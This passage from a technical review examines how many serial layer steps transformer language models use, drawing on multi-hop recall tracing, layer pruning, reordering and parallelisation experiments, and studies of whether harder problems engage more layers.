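On average, the middle entity appears before the answer in every model. The averages come from partly different queries, because Patchscopes found the middle entity in only 46 to 75 per cent of the correct cases. But the order agrees with a separate experiment in which Biran and colleagues stopped the last token from attending to the end of the first hop, seven layers at a time. They detected information passing between the two positions in 78 to 97 per cent of correct cases, counting a case if it was detected by this test or by either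 of two ways of reading the last token.

This order may explain why a model can store both facts and still fail to combine them. The model stores facts in the weights of particular layers. By the time the stream represents John Lennon, the layers that store his wife's name may already have run. To chain facts freely, a model would have to store many of them twice, in earlier layers for use as a first hop and in later ones for use as a second.

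Back-patching tests this explanation. It saves the stream after a later layer $s$, puts it back at the same position after an earlier layer $t$, and runs the model on from there. The layers in between therefore run twice, and the longest possible chain grows from $L$ to $L + s - t$ layer steps. Back-patching could repair the share of failures given in the table when applied at the last token, and 32 to 66 per cent when applied at the end of the first hop.

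These percentages are upper limits on what extra layers would achieve, because Biran and colleagues counted a failure as repaired if any pair of layers gave the right answer. A 32-layer model has 496 such pairs. If each pair independently had a one in a thousand chance of giving the right answer by accident, 39 per cent of failures would look repairable. However, the successes are spread unevenly. In LLaMA 2 13B, patches at the last token work best when they move a state from the upper layers to the lower ones, as the explanation predicts. There is weaker direct evidence that queries fail because the middle entity appears too late. It appeared later in failed queries than in correct ones in four of the six models, but slightly earlier in LLaMA 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B.

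*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) found a related asymmetry. Models that knew both facts combined them reliably when the second hop resembled what they had seen in training, but failed otherwise. The paper proposes running the same layers repeatedly, which would let a model use a fact learned for one hop in the other. Back-patching similarly reuses layers, but in a model that has already been trained.

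### Answers that appear before the middle step

The order is less regular in questions with more than two hops. *Layer-Order Inversion* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026; a different group from the one that proposed averaging) applied Patchscopes to questions with up to four hops. If models resolved each hop in turn, every middle entity should become readable before the answer, as happens in two-hop questions. But in four-hop questions that Llama 3 8B answered correctly, the final answer becomes readable at the last token at layer 4.2 on average, while the first middle entity becomes readable at the subject's name only at layer 5.6.

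One proposal is that early layers recall many loosely associated facts at once and later attention layers pick out the relevant ones. For example, a question that ends by asking for a continent has only a handful of possible answers, and the model may recall some of them from the wording alone. On this account, models most often reach an answer through a neat sequence of hops, but they can also reach it in other ways.

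Being able to read the answer early doesn't show that the model uses it, so Liu, Liu and colleagues also replaced activations with corrupted ones. In the older and weaker GPT-J, corrupting early layers at the end of the question did more harm than corrupting them at the subject's name, and the effect grew with the number of hops. The same corruption did much less harm in Llama 3 8B, so the stronger model seems to depend more on working forward from the subject. These results are good evidence against treating every correct multi-hop answer as a chain with one step per hop, but they don't undermine the California swap, in which changing the middle step changed the answer.

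### How many steps models manage without writing them down

A correct answer without written reasoning puts a rough lower limit on the computation a model can do in one pass, provided the model couldn't have guessed or memorised it. The sample sizes in *Layer-Order Inversion* imply that when Llama 3 8B knew every fact a question required, it correctly answered 59 per cent of two-hop questions (609 of 1,029), 41 per cent of three-hop questions and 41 per cent of four-hop questions. For GPT-J, the figures are 44, 27 and 19 per cent. Llama may do as well on four hops as on three because some of the longer questions have answers that are easy to guess.

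*Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) removes that possibility by using invented facts. Models including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o, after finetuning on these facts, failed to combine two of them without written steps, but could succeed when one fact was invented and the other was real. A real fact appears in many contexts during pretraining, so a model may have stored it in more of the places where a chain could use it. This would fit the explanation from lateness, though the experiment doesn't test it.

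Storage can't be the whole problem, because models also fail when the prompt contains both facts. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) gave newly pretrained models a person's birth year indirectly, so that they had to follow a link to another person and then retrieve the year. Guessing would be right 33.3 per cent of the time. Only transformers with 8 billion parameters, trained on a trillion tokens, did clearly better. They scored about 50 per cent, but lost most of that advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of background text. Every other configuration stayed within five percentage points of guessing. Evidently, a model can have dozens of layers without learning to use two of them in sequence for this task.

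In *The Depth Ceiling*, Xu, Jettkant and Ruis (2026) tested longer chains with star-shaped graphs, in which several branches of equal length lead out from a central node. The prompt lists the connections and names the node at the end of one branch, and the model must immediately name the first node of that branch. Since all branches look alike, the model has to trace the connections from one node to the other. The researchers counted a model as able to handle a branch length if it beat guessing by a statistically clear margin for at least one number of branches, so the following lengths don't imply high accuracy.

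| Model | Training or prompting | Longest branch handled |
|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer transformer, 1.6 million parameters | Trained from scratch on one length | 3 |
| Qwen3-32B and GPT-4o | Finetuned on one length | 5 |
| GPT-5.4, with its hidden reasoning switched off | Examples in the prompt | 7 |

The limit seems to lie in learning the method rather than carrying it out. Models finetuned on branches of length six, seven or eight never did better than guessing, yet models finetuned on length five could handle lengths up to eight. Xu and colleagues also cite earlier work in which small transformers reached at least 15 steps after training on a mixture of short and long problems. When they let models write out the path, 20 training updates were enough for them to learn branches of length 20.

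Tracing a branch of length seven from the last node back to the first takes six lookups, but a transformer could do some of them in parallel. If it first links every node to its neighbour towards the centre, then to that neighbour's neighbour, each further round doubles the distance covered. Four rounds reach eight nodes back, so GPT-5.4's result guarantees only about four serial lookups. The small transformer's attention patterns suggest that it backtracks along the path from the end, but nobody outside OpenAI can inspect GPT-5.4 in this way.

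### Training deeper models instead of wider ones

If models use layers in succession, having fewer layers should hurt most on problems that need many steps, even if the layers are wider. *Physics of Language Models: Part 2.1* (2024) tested this by training models with 4, 8, 12, 16 and 20 layers, in two sizes, on artificial problems in the style of grade-school maths. The 4-layer models did poorly even with a residual stream 1,920 numbers wide. Such a model has about 177 million weights in its layers, by the usual estimate of $12Ld^2$ weights for $L$ layers of width $d$, which is enough for a 20-layer model about 860 wide.

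Before the models write out a solution, they have to work backwards from the question to work out which quantity to calculate first. Part 2.1 found that the required depth increased with the length of this unwritten reasoning. When the training solutions included the backward reasoning as text, the models needed less depth. This is stronger evidence for serial computation than if deep models had simply performed better, because writing down intermediate results specifically relieves a shortage of serial steps. However, the models were trained only on these problems, and a model trained on ordinary text may make less use of its layers.

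Evidence from language tasks is less favourable to depth. In 2023, Petty and colleagues tested compositional generalisation, which means combining familiar elements in new ways. Among models with equal numbers of parameters, deeper ones generalised better after finetuning, but the benefit of further layers shrank quickly. Csordás and colleagues cite this work as showing that more layers do not help, which is a stronger claim than Petty and colleagues made. This result and the findings in Part 2.1 both make sense if a task needs a certain number of steps and layers beyond that number add little. Theorists have also proved that transformers with too few layers can't perform some composition tasks unless they are extremely wide.

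Csordás and colleagues also compared 132 open base models (models not further trained as assistants) from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking. They predicted each model's score from its number of layers, the width of its residual stream and the width of its MLPs. Depth was a highly significant predictor (p < 0.0001), and it remained so when they controlled for differences between model families.

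This result is only a correlation. Developers who build deeper models may also train them on more or better data, and the regression didn't include data as a predictor. It also doesn't separate depth from size, since at a fixed width, a model with 80 layers has about twice as many parameters as one with 40. Even if depth itself caused the higher scores, the layers need not compute in successive steps, because averaging over many similar layers would also reduce errors as models get deeper.

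### How much of a tall stack a short chain needs

Serial chains therefore exist in trained models, and some answers depend on them, but the chains researchers have traced are short. To answer one two-hop query, LLaMA 3 70B must recognise "Imagine", retrieve John Lennon, move that result to the last position and retrieve Yoko Ono. Even if each of these four stages took three serial steps, the chain would be only twelve steps long, and the model has 80 layers. A model can combine facts in this way and still have a low effective depth in the serial sense.

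The timing is also compatible with the division into two halves. In LLaMA 3 70B, both the middle entity and the answer become readable before layer 31 on average. In the 48 per cent of correct cases where Biran and colleagues could detect it, the first MLP update to favour the token that the model will output comes at layer 68 on average. The model could thus chain the facts mainly in the first half and turn the result into a prediction in the second.

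However, none of these experiments puts an upper limit on the length of the chain. John Lennon becomes readable only after 27 layers, and those layers could contain a long sequence of dependent steps or many parallel contributions to the same result. Graphs of features don't settle this, because a single group labelled "Texas" can include features from several layers. If each of those layers refines what the one below it wrote, the group itself contains a sequence of dependent steps.

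## Whether a layer that can be removed was doing nothing

Removing layers can put an upper limit on how many steps a model takes, which tracing individual chains can't do. If an 80-layer model still answers a question after losing 40 of its layers, then 40 layer steps are enough for that answer. *ShortGPT* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) goes further, concluding from experiments of this kind that some layers contribute very little to how a model works. That conclusion needs more support, because a model can still give an answer after losing a layer that was helping to produce it.

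### Choosing the layers to remove

There are about 28 million ways to remove nine layers from a 32-layer model, so researchers usually score the layers first and remove the ones that score lowest. Men and colleagues use a score called Block Influence, which compares the direction of the residual stream before and after a layer:

$$\mathrm{BI}_l = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{h_{l-1}\cdot h_l}{\|h_{l-1}\|\,\|h_l\|}\right].$$

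The average $\mathbb{E}$ runs over the tokens of a sample text. A score of 0 means the layer leaves the direction of the stream unchanged.

Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, instead score a whole block of $n$ consecutive layers. Their angular distance is the angle between the stream before the block and the stream after it, as a fraction of a half-turn:

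$$d(l, l+n) = \frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\left(\frac{h_l\cdot h_{l+n}}{\|h_l\|\,\|h_{l+n}\|}\right).$$

One pruning method measures the distance between a block's input and output at the last token of each text, averages it over many texts, and removes the block with the smallest average. The layer after the removed block then receives that block's input.

Suppose the stream is (10, 0) and a layer adds (0, 5). The cosine between the old and new streams is 0.894, so the Block Influence is 0.106. The angle is 26.6 degrees, so the angular distance is 0.148. If the next layer adds (0, −5), it gets the same two scores but returns the stream to (10, 0), so the angular distance across both layers is 0. Scoring consecutive layers together can therefore identify layers that cancel each other out. Neither score depends on the stream's length, so a layer that doubles the stream from (10, 0) to (20, 0) scores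 0 on both, even though it halves the relative size of every later update.

Both scores also tend to fall with depth even when every layer does distinct work. In the idealised case where all updates are the same size and perpendicular to each other, the cosine between the stream before and after the next layer is $\sqrt{n/(n+1)}$ after $n$ layers. The Block Influence is then 0.106 after 4 layers and 0.0077 after 64. Men and colleagues derive a similar decline for untrained pre-norm models and take it to suggest that deep layers may matter little.

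A score based on the model's output can select a different layer for removal than a score based on the similarity between its states. *No Free Swap* (Garcia, 2026) compared two ways of choosing one layer to remove from the 36-layer Qwen3-8B. Choosing by the CKA similarity between states selected layer 7, and removing it raised perplexity by 9.6 per cent. Choosing by how little the predictions changed when two layers were swapped selected layer 17, and removing it raised perplexity by 2.5 per cent.

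### Removing up to half of the stack

Gromov and colleagues pruned seven models with 32 to 80 layers. After removing a block of layers, they healed the model by finetuning it on 164 or 328 million tokens of web text. They used QLoRA, which stores the original weights at 4-bit precision and trains small matrices added to them. They then measured accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gets 25 per cent. Accuracy stayed fairly level as they removed more layers, and then fell abruptly to chance.

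| Models | Share of layers removed when MMLU accuracy collapses |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 (7B, 13B and 70B) | 45–55% |
| Mistral 7B | 35% |
| Phi-2 | 25% |
| Qwen (first generation) | 20% |

BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions about short passages, gave a similar pattern.

Deep layers mostly have small angular distances, but blocks that include the last layer have some of the largest, and Gromov and colleagues advise never removing that layer. Men and colleagues found that removing the whole last layer of Llama 2 7B raised perplexity from 7.60 to 13.37. Removing only its MLP raised perplexity to 12.35, while removing only its attention raised it to 7.65. They suggest that the last MLP works as part of the output step, which would fit the confidence-adjusting neurons that other researchers have found there.

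After healing, the loss on ordinary web text rises slowly and steadily as more layers are removed, even while MMLU accuracy stays level, and it continues smoothly through the point where MMLU accuracy collapses. Layers that seem unnecessary for MMLU were therefore helping to predict text.

Pruning lowers accuracy on mathematics sooner. When Gromov and colleagues tested Llama 2 70B, any amount of pruning reduced its accuracy on GSM8K and on HellaSwag, where the model picks the most sensible continuation of a short description. But MMLU accuracy stayed level over a range of pruning, even when the model wrote out its reasoning before answering. They take this as early evidence that deep layers matter more for reasoning than for recalling knowledge, and that small errors don't necessarily build up over a long answer.

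The division between knowledge and reasoning is less clear than the GSM8K result alone suggests, since choosing a sensible continuation doesn't seem to need more reasoning than answering an exam question. The test with written reasoning is also weak, because writing out its reasoning didn't help even the intact model, which scored only about 43 per cent that way, against 69 per cent when it answered directly.

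### What healing repairs

Gromov and colleagues also tried removing the deepest layers except the last one, a rule that needs no measurements. Without healing, accuracy on MMLU and BoolQ drops quickly towards chance, and the loss climbs after only a few removals. With healing, the rule does almost as well as choosing the block by angular distance, both on the two question sets and on the loss.

They conclude that healing mainly repairs the break between the layers that remain, and doesn't teach the model new knowledge. The amount of training supports this, because healing used 328 million tokens, less than 0.02 per cent of the two trillion on which Meta trained Llama 2. Healing also evidently doesn't restore lost facts, because in models with too many layers removed, it brings the loss back close to normal but leaves MMLU accuracy at chance.

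However, finetuning the pruned model may teach the remaining layers some of the removed layers' work. Under the simple rule, the last layer receives the stream from a much earlier layer, in a form it wasn't trained on. If the removed layers mostly converted that stream into a form the last layer could use, a short finetuning could teach the remaining layers to do the conversion in fewer steps. The tuned lens does something similar with one trained matrix per layer. A healed model therefore shows that a shallower network can do the task with little extra training, but not that the original network's deep layers were doing nothing.

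Retraining also has limits as a way to make up for missing layers. Men and colleagues replaced nine missing layers of Llama 2 7B with small MLPs and retrained the model. Its average score over 13 tests rose from 41.2 to 43.2, still below the intact model's 47.8. In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) skipped some of the middle layers of Llama 2 7B and then finetuned it on science exam questions. Finetuning improved accuracy when fewer than 30 per cent of the layers were missing and reduced it when more were.

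### Reordering layers and running them in parallel

Reordering layers or running them in parallel tests serial dependence more directly than removing them does, because it keeps every layer and changes only the input each one receives. Lad and colleagues swapped neighbouring layers. Sun and colleagues rearranged the whole middle of the stack, mostly in Llama 2 7B and without finetuning.

Researchers reversed the middle layers, shuffled them, ran them in parallel on the same input, skipped them, or replaced each with a copy of the centre layer. Shuffling and reversing did less damage than skipping, which means many layers still contribute something useful when they run out of order. Reversing, which puts every pair of layers in the wrong order, did more damage than shuffling. Mistral 7B behaved much like Llama 2 7B, but Pythia-6.9B was less robust, especially to changes of order.

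Copying the centre layer was by far the worst option, and Sun and colleagues conclude that the middle layers perform different functions. The result is evidence against the layers being exact duplicates, but weaker evidence against Liu and colleagues' proposal that layers average out one another's errors. Ten layers with independent errors of equal size have a combined error about 3.2 times as large as one layer's, whereas ten copies of one layer have a combined error ten times as large. Copying should therefore do serious harm even if all ten layers were approximating the same function. Sun and colleagues did find that repeating the centre layer pushed the stream away from its usual states.

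The order of the layers mattered most for mathematics and for the science questions. Running layers in parallel lowered accuracy gradually on every test except GSM8K, where it fell steeply. In one GSM8K problem about the price of three sets of clothes, the parallel model set up the right calculations but wrote that 16.50 times 3 is 50.50. A single example proves little, but we'd expect this kind of error if arithmetic needs some layers to run in sequence.

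The way Sun and colleagues combined parallel layers makes the general result harder to interpret. They averaged the outputs of $M$ layers, which gives

$$h + \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l} f_l(h),$$

so each layer's update has only $1/M$ of its normal size. Part of the damage may come from this shrinkage and not from lost dependence. They also found that feeding the average back through the same layers several times improved the scores, and that the best number of repetitions was roughly proportional to $M$. They suggest that some layers contribute only after others have added what they respond to. But repeating the step about $M$ times would also help by making up for the division by $M$.

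Calvo González, Paliotta and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging the true depth of LLMs*, avoid this problem by adding the parallel updates at full size. This would leave the output unchanged if none of the parallel layers used the others' results. The table shows the effect on the perplexity of Llama 2 7B.

| Change | Layers affected | Perplexity | Depth after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 6.2 | 32 |
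| Random order | 15 to 25 | 9.1 | 32 |
| All in parallel | 17 to 27 | 9.3 | 23 |
| Neighbouring pairs in parallel | 4 to 29 | 9.1 | 19 |

The model still works after these changes, but it predicts text noticeably less well. Perplexity rises from 6.2 to 9.1, which means that the typical probability of the correct next token falls from about 16 per cent to 11 per cent. Running layers in groups of three worked less well than running them in pairs.

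Pairing removes dependence only within each pair. Each pair still receives the output of all the pairs below it, so a chain of up to 19 steps can remain. Pairing therefore tests dependence between neighbouring layers more than between distant ones. In the six-layer arithmetic toy, pairing the layers removes only one vote for "35", as does swapping layers 1 and 2. Running layers 17 to 27 in parallel is a stricter test because it breaks every link among them. It raised perplexity slightly more than pairing did, though it affected fewer than half as many layers.

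Layers were paired to speed up text generation, which ran about 1.20 times as fast on average on two processors. The models kept 95 to 99 per cent of their accuracy without retraining. *CQIL* (2024) had earlier proposed a similar scheme that groups layers 9 to 30 of LLaMA-7B into pairs and leaves the bottom and top layers in sequence. In the fast version built by Calvo González and colleagues, the two attention sublayers run first, and both MLPs then read the stream with both results added. The upper layer's MLP can therefore still use the lower layer's attention output, so the accuracy figures are weaker evidence that the layers are independent than a fully parallel version would give.

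### Choosing an answer and writing one

A model that has lost layers can look nearly intact or badly damaged depending on the test. After Men and colleagues removed nine of Llama 2 7B's 32 layers, its MMLU score fell only from 45.4 to 44.0, but its score on XSum, which asks for a summary of a news article, fell from 19.4 to 0.7. When they removed nine layers from a compressed 4-bit version of the model, perplexity rose from 8.0 to 40.8 while the MMLU score went from 43.2 to 43.4.

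This can happen because multiple-choice tests are usually scored by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted answers. Suppose the correct answer is A, and an intact model gives A a probability of 60 per cent and splits the rest among B, C and D. A damaged model gives 99 per cent to "the", 0.4 per cent to A and less to each of the other letters. Both models are marked correct because they rank A above B, C and D, but the damaged model would write "the" if it had to write its answer.

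To test how scoring affects the results, Song and colleagues removed one layer at a time from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B and scored the models' answers to MMLU questions in three ways. Two used likelihood, and the third required the model to write its answer. With likelihood scoring, accuracy fell mainly when they removed one of the earliest layers. With written answers, removing a middle or deep layer also lowered accuracy substantially.

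The benchmark and the missing layers were the same, so this is good evidence that deep layers appear useless partly because of how the model is scored. Song and colleagues infer that the deeper layers support reasoning over several steps and consistency over long passages. But a model can also score lower because it no longer writes its answer in the expected form, even if it still ranks the right option first. Scoring written answers can therefore exaggerate a loss of knowledge, while likelihood scoring can hide a loss of fluency.

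On GSM8K, where the model has to write out a solution, removing layers such as 6, 23 or 35 from Qwen3-8B lowered accuracy sharply, by more than 50 percentage points in the worst cases. Layer 35 is the last layer, counting from 0, and most of the damage from removing it came from losing a small number of its attention heads. In Llama 3.1 8B, accuracy depended mainly on shallow and middle layers, so the evidence that reasoning needs the deepest layers is stronger for Qwen than for Llama.

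A pruned model can sometimes still write long answers. When Men and colleagues removed about a quarter of Llama 2 13B, its XSum score fell from 23.5 to 17.6, a much smaller loss than in the 7B model. They suspect that errors accumulate as a model writes and that this affects larger models less, but they didn't test the explanation.

### Calibration and combined removals

Most pruning methods use a sample of text or questions, called the calibration data, to decide which layers to remove. In *Rethinking Layer Redundancy*, Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared two kinds of calibration on three 8B models, using seven search methods for each. For the first, they searched for the removals that least increased perplexity on web text. For the second, they used common-sense questions and searched for the removals that best preserved the margin by which the right answer is more likely than the wrong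 ones. They removed seven or nine layers and did not fine-tune the models afterwards.

The search mostly removed neighbouring layers in the middle and later parts of the stack when calibrated on perplexity, and more widely spread layers when calibrated on questions. The effect on perplexity could be very large. The table gives results for Qwen3-8B after the search scored each layer once and removed the nine whose removal it scored as least harmful.

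| Calibration | Average perplexity on three texts | Average accuracy on six tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (intact model) | 15.6 | 74.1% |
| Perplexity on web text | 32.4 | 54.7% |
| Answer margin on common-sense questions | 54,071 | 53.3% |

A perplexity of 54,071 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among 54,071 tokens. It can no longer predict text at all, yet its accuracy is still well above the roughly 38 per cent that guessing would give. This is an extreme case, since another search method with the same calibration found nine layers whose removal left perplexity at 61 and accuracy at 60.6 per cent.

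If a layer did nothing, removing it would be harmless under either calibration. The choice of different layers doesn't by itself show that the others are necessary, because the search has to remove a fixed number of layers and picks those whose removal does the least harm. But the increase in perplexity shows that the layers removed when calibrating on questions were important for ordinary text. The comparison can't separate the effect of the text from that of the objective, because both changed together. Kim and colleagues also ran each setting with only one random seed.

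Changing the calibration moved average accuracy by at most 5.8 points, while changing the search method moved it by up to 7.5. Results also vary among vision transformers. *Does the VGGT Family Need All Its Layers?* (2026) surveys studies in which the similarity between layers depends on architecture, training method and model size.

Search methods matter because the effects of removing layers don't simply add up. Write $\Delta(S)$ for the increase in loss after removing a set of layers $S$. Kim and colleagues start from the known problem that, for two separate sets,

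$$\Delta(S_1\cup S_2) \neq \Delta(S_1)+\Delta(S_2)$$

in general, because removing one layer changes the input of the layers above it. In the arithmetic toy, all five multiplying layers pass a test that removes one layer at a time, although the answer needs three of them. The reverse can happen with two layers that cancel each other out. Removing either one alone may do harm, while removing both changes nothing.

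More elaborate searches account for such combinations, but they didn't always help. With seven layers removed and calibration on questions, removing layers one at a time and rescoring after each step raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 55.4 to 61.0 per cent. For Llama 3.1 8B, scoring the layers once gave 62.5 per cent, and no other search method did better.

### When later layers compensate

A useful layer can also seem unnecessary because of self-repair. When researchers disable one part of a model, later parts sometimes change their output and make up for some of the loss. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues found that disabling one attention layer led another to compensate, and they named this the Hydra effect. They also found late MLPs that normally lower the score of the leading token.

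Suppose an MLP subtracts half of the total score that the layers below it give the right token. If that total is 6, of which one layer contributes 2, the MLP subtracts 3 and the final score is 3. Without that one layer, the total is 4, the MLP subtracts 2, and the final score is 2. Removing the layer lowers the final score by only 1, even though the layer contributed 2 directly.

Normalisation can have a similar effect without any special mechanism. If the stream consists of three perpendicular updates of length 1, removing one reduces the stream's length from $\sqrt{3}$ to $\sqrt{2}$. The final normalisation then makes the other two about 22 per cent larger than with all three present. If both favour the right token, its score falls by less than the removed update contributed.

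If later layers compensate for a skipped layer, their updates should change. In Csordás and colleagues' experiments on Llama 3.1 70B, skipping a layer in the second half changed later updates only slightly, so compensation within that half is probably limited. Skipping an early layer changed later updates a good deal, so compensation may matter more there, but we can't tell from the size of a change whether it is compensation or damage.

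### Models trained to run with layers missing

Ordinary language models tolerate missing layers without being trained to, but some methods train for this tolerance. Stochastic depth, which Huang and colleagues introduced for image networks in 2016, bypasses randomly chosen blocks during training. LayerDrop, from Fan, Grave and Joulin in 2019, does the same with transformer layers, so that users can later extract a shallower model without finetuning. LayerSkip, from Elhoushi and colleagues in 2024, skips later layers more often than early ones and also trains the model to predict from middle layers, so that the model can stop early.

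Robustness in such a model is weak evidence of how an ordinary model uses its layers, because random skipping changes what training rewards. If each layer has a 20 per cent chance of being absent, a chain of steps that needs five particular layers is complete only 33 per cent of the time, and one that needs ten only 11 per cent. Training should therefore favour short chains, or several copies of the same step in different layers. Both would make the model easier to prune, even if every layer did useful work.

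Gromov and colleagues suggest layer dropout and early exit as ways to make models use their layers more equally. But a model that can lose any layer can't rely heavily on a particular sequence of them, so equal use may limit long chains of layers that depend on each other. How much this hurts performance would depend on how many tasks need such chains.

### Limits on depth and evidence of idleness

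Removing layers or running them in parallel sets an upper limit on the serial steps that an answer requires. Any token that Llama 2 7B still predicts correctly when layers 4 to 29 run in parallel, two at a time, needs at most 19 layer steps. The limit applies only to predictions that remain correct after the change, so it doesn't cover the GSM8K problems that pruned models get wrong. It also describes only the altered model, and the original may reach the same answer by a longer route or by several routes at once.

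A failed removal is no easier to interpret. The model may have needed a result that the missing layer computed, or the next layer may have failed because its input was unfamiliar. Models pruned with the simple rule recover after healing, which shows that unfamiliar input can account for a large share of the damage. Comparing removal with parallel running helps. If removing a layer harms performance but running it alongside its neighbour does not, the layer contributes something without depending on that neighbour.

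To show that part of a model is idle, researchers need evidence of what it does, as well as evidence that removing it is harmless. Attention sinks come close to meeting this standard. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that heads that attend mostly to the first token, called sink heads, are concentrated in deeper layers, and that removing them consistently leaves accuracy near its normal level. Removing other heads had more variable effects and sometimes lowered accuracy. Sink heads copy almost nothing, so removing them should have little effect. But this evidence covers only individual heads, and the MLP in the same layer may still be essential, as it is in the last layer of Llama 2 7B.

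## Whether harder problems use more layers

Pruning results average over many inputs, so a layer that hardly matters for most of them could still be essential for a few hard ones. A model could learn to rely on its later layers only when a problem needs a longer chain of steps, which Curth et al. call adaptive depth use. They found some signs of it in larger pretrained models and clearer signs after finetuning. Earlier studies by Csordás et al. and Hu et al. had looked for it in Llama and Qwen models and found none.

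Each serial step needs at least one more layer, so a model could finish a two-step problem at an earlier layer than a four-step one. A model that applies one fixed procedure to every problem would use the same range of layers for both.

### The depth score

Csordás and colleagues built their score on the version of the skipping experiment that measures effects on later tokens. For each skipped layer $l$, they average the changes in the updates of all higher layers to get one number, $e_l$. The depth score is the average layer index, weighted by these effects:

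$$d = \frac{\sum_{l} l\,e_l}{\sum_{l} e_l}.$$

Suppose the layers of a six-layer model have effects of 3, 2, 1, 0, 0 and 0 on an easy problem. The score is (1×3 + 2×2 + 3×1)/6, or about 1.7. If the effects on a harder problem are the same except that layers 4 and 5 each have an effect of 1, the score rises to 19/8, or about 2.4.

They calculated the score for MATH, a set of competition problems graded by difficulty, and for MQuAKE, a set of questions with two to four hops, using 20 random examples at each level. The score stayed flat as difficulty or the number of hops increased, in Llama 3.1 8B and 70B and in three Qwen 3 models. A second version of the score, based on how much skipping each layer changes later predictions, gave the same result.

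Twenty examples per level may be too few to detect a modest trend, and the score can miss some kinds of adaptive depth use altogether. It measures where the effects are centred but not how widely they are spread across layers. In a six-layer model, the score is 3.5 if layers 3 and 4 have equal effects and the others have none, or if all six have equal effects, so a harder problem could involve three times as many layers without changing the score. The score also leaves out extra work at the position where the model is about to produce a token, because changes are never measured at the positions where layers are skipped.

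### Erasing what a token holds

Two further tests by Csordás and colleagues examine individual tokens of a prompt. Residual erasure removes the information at one position after one layer by replacing the residual stream there with that layer's average over many GSM8K tokens, then runs the rest of the model as usual. If the answer's probabilities change, later layers still depended on the information at that position. Repeating this at every layer shows how far into the model each token stays important.

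Integrated gradients estimate importance without replacing anything. The method moves a state gradually from a baseline $x'$ to its actual value $x$ and adds up how strongly the output $F$ responds along the way:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + \alpha(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha.$$

The contributions sum to the total change in the output. For $F = x_1x_2$ with a baseline of zero and actual values of 2 and 3, each factor gets a contribution of 3, for a total of 6.

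In Llama 3.1 8B, both methods showed that all the tokens of a simple arithmetic question mattered about equally until the middle of the network, and very little after that. If the model worked through the expression in order, the numbers for the last operation should have stayed important until later layers, because it would need them only after finishing the earlier operations. The pattern was less clear for a two-hop question, but the second half of the layers again had little effect. The 70B model behaved the same way. The Qwen 3 models kept using the tokens until later layers, but the tokens needed for later steps did not stay important any longer than those needed for earlier steps.

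These tests give good evidence that the models don't fetch numbers one at a time as each operation needs them. They are weaker evidence against serial computation, because erasing a token has no effect once other positions have copied its information. Suppose the last position collects all three numbers of (3 + 4) × 5 by layer 10, adds in layer 11 and multiplies in layer 12. Erasing any of the numbers at its original position after layer 10 would have no effect, even though the calculation takes two serial steps. The results also come from only a few individual prompts.

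### Three criteria on three benchmarks

Hu and colleagues compared whole benchmarks instead of difficulty levels within one. From easiest to hardest, they used HellaSwag, GSM8K and the 2024 AIME, a math contest for strong high-school students. For Qwen2.5 models from 1.5B to 32B, they tested a base version, an instruction-tuned version and one that DeepSeek had finetuned on output from its reasoning model R1. The R1-distilled versions write long chains of reasoning before answering.

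The table gives effective depth in the settling sense, as a share of all layers, under the three criteria described earlier. Each cell lists the values for HellaSwag, GSM8K and AIME, in that order.

| Model | Updates start to reinforce the stream | KL divergence below half its maximum | Top-five overlap above 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.58, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.85, 0.90 | 0.96, 0.96, 0.96 |
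| 14B, R1-distilled | 0.56, 0.65, 0.65 | 0.85, 0.83, 0.88 | 0.94, 0.94, 0.94 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.69, 0.73, 0.73 | 0.95, 0.91, 0.94 | 0.97, 0.94, 0.95 |
| 32B, R1-distilled | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73 | 0.92, 0.88, 0.91 | 0.97, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 0.61, 0.43, 0.61 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.86 | 0.89, 0.89, 0.89 |
| 1.5B, R1-distilled | 0.64, 0.61, 0.64 | 0.75, 0.07, 0.89 | 0.86, 0.86, 0.89 |

On AIME, the effective depth of models distilled on R1's reasoning differs from that of their base versions by at most two layers, at every size and under every criterion. Hu and colleagues conclude that the distilled models reason better because they work through longer texts, not because they compute more deeply for each token.

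Task difficulty makes little difference either. Averaged over all twelve models, going from HellaSwag to AIME raises the reinforcement ratio by about 0.04 and the KL ratio by about 0.03, and lowers the overlap ratio by less than 0.01. The reinforcement ratio rises in seven models and falls in none. But HellaSwag consists of everyday prose and AIME of mathematics, so these changes could come from the kind of text rather than the difficulty. From GSM8K to AIME, which are both mathematics, the reinforcement ratio rises in three models, falls in four and stays the same in five.

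The estimated depth depends much more on the criterion than on the task. For Qwen2.5-32B on GSM8K, the three criteria give estimates up to 13 layers apart, while none of them changes by more than three layers across the three tasks. Some entries are also hard to believe, such as the R1-distilled 1.5B model settling at 0.07 of its depth on GSM8K but at 0.89 on AIME. A rule that takes the first layer below a threshold can produce such jumps, because a brief early dip in a curve counts as settling even if the curve rises again. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the measures are somewhat unstable. Their results are good evidence against a large shift with difficulty, but the measures couldn't reliably detect a shift of two or three layers.

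### Family stories with counted hops

To control difficulty and measurement more tightly, Curth and colleagues generated short stories in which each sentence gives one family relation, such as "Michael has a son called John. John has a sister named Elizabeth." The last sentence breaks off before the word that states how two of the people are related. The model must combine between two and ten relations to find that word, and the stories contain no distracting facts. The answer is always one of 14 single tokens, such as "daughter" or "uncle", so the model has to finish the work in one pass. The researchers generated 100 test stories for each number of relations to be combined.

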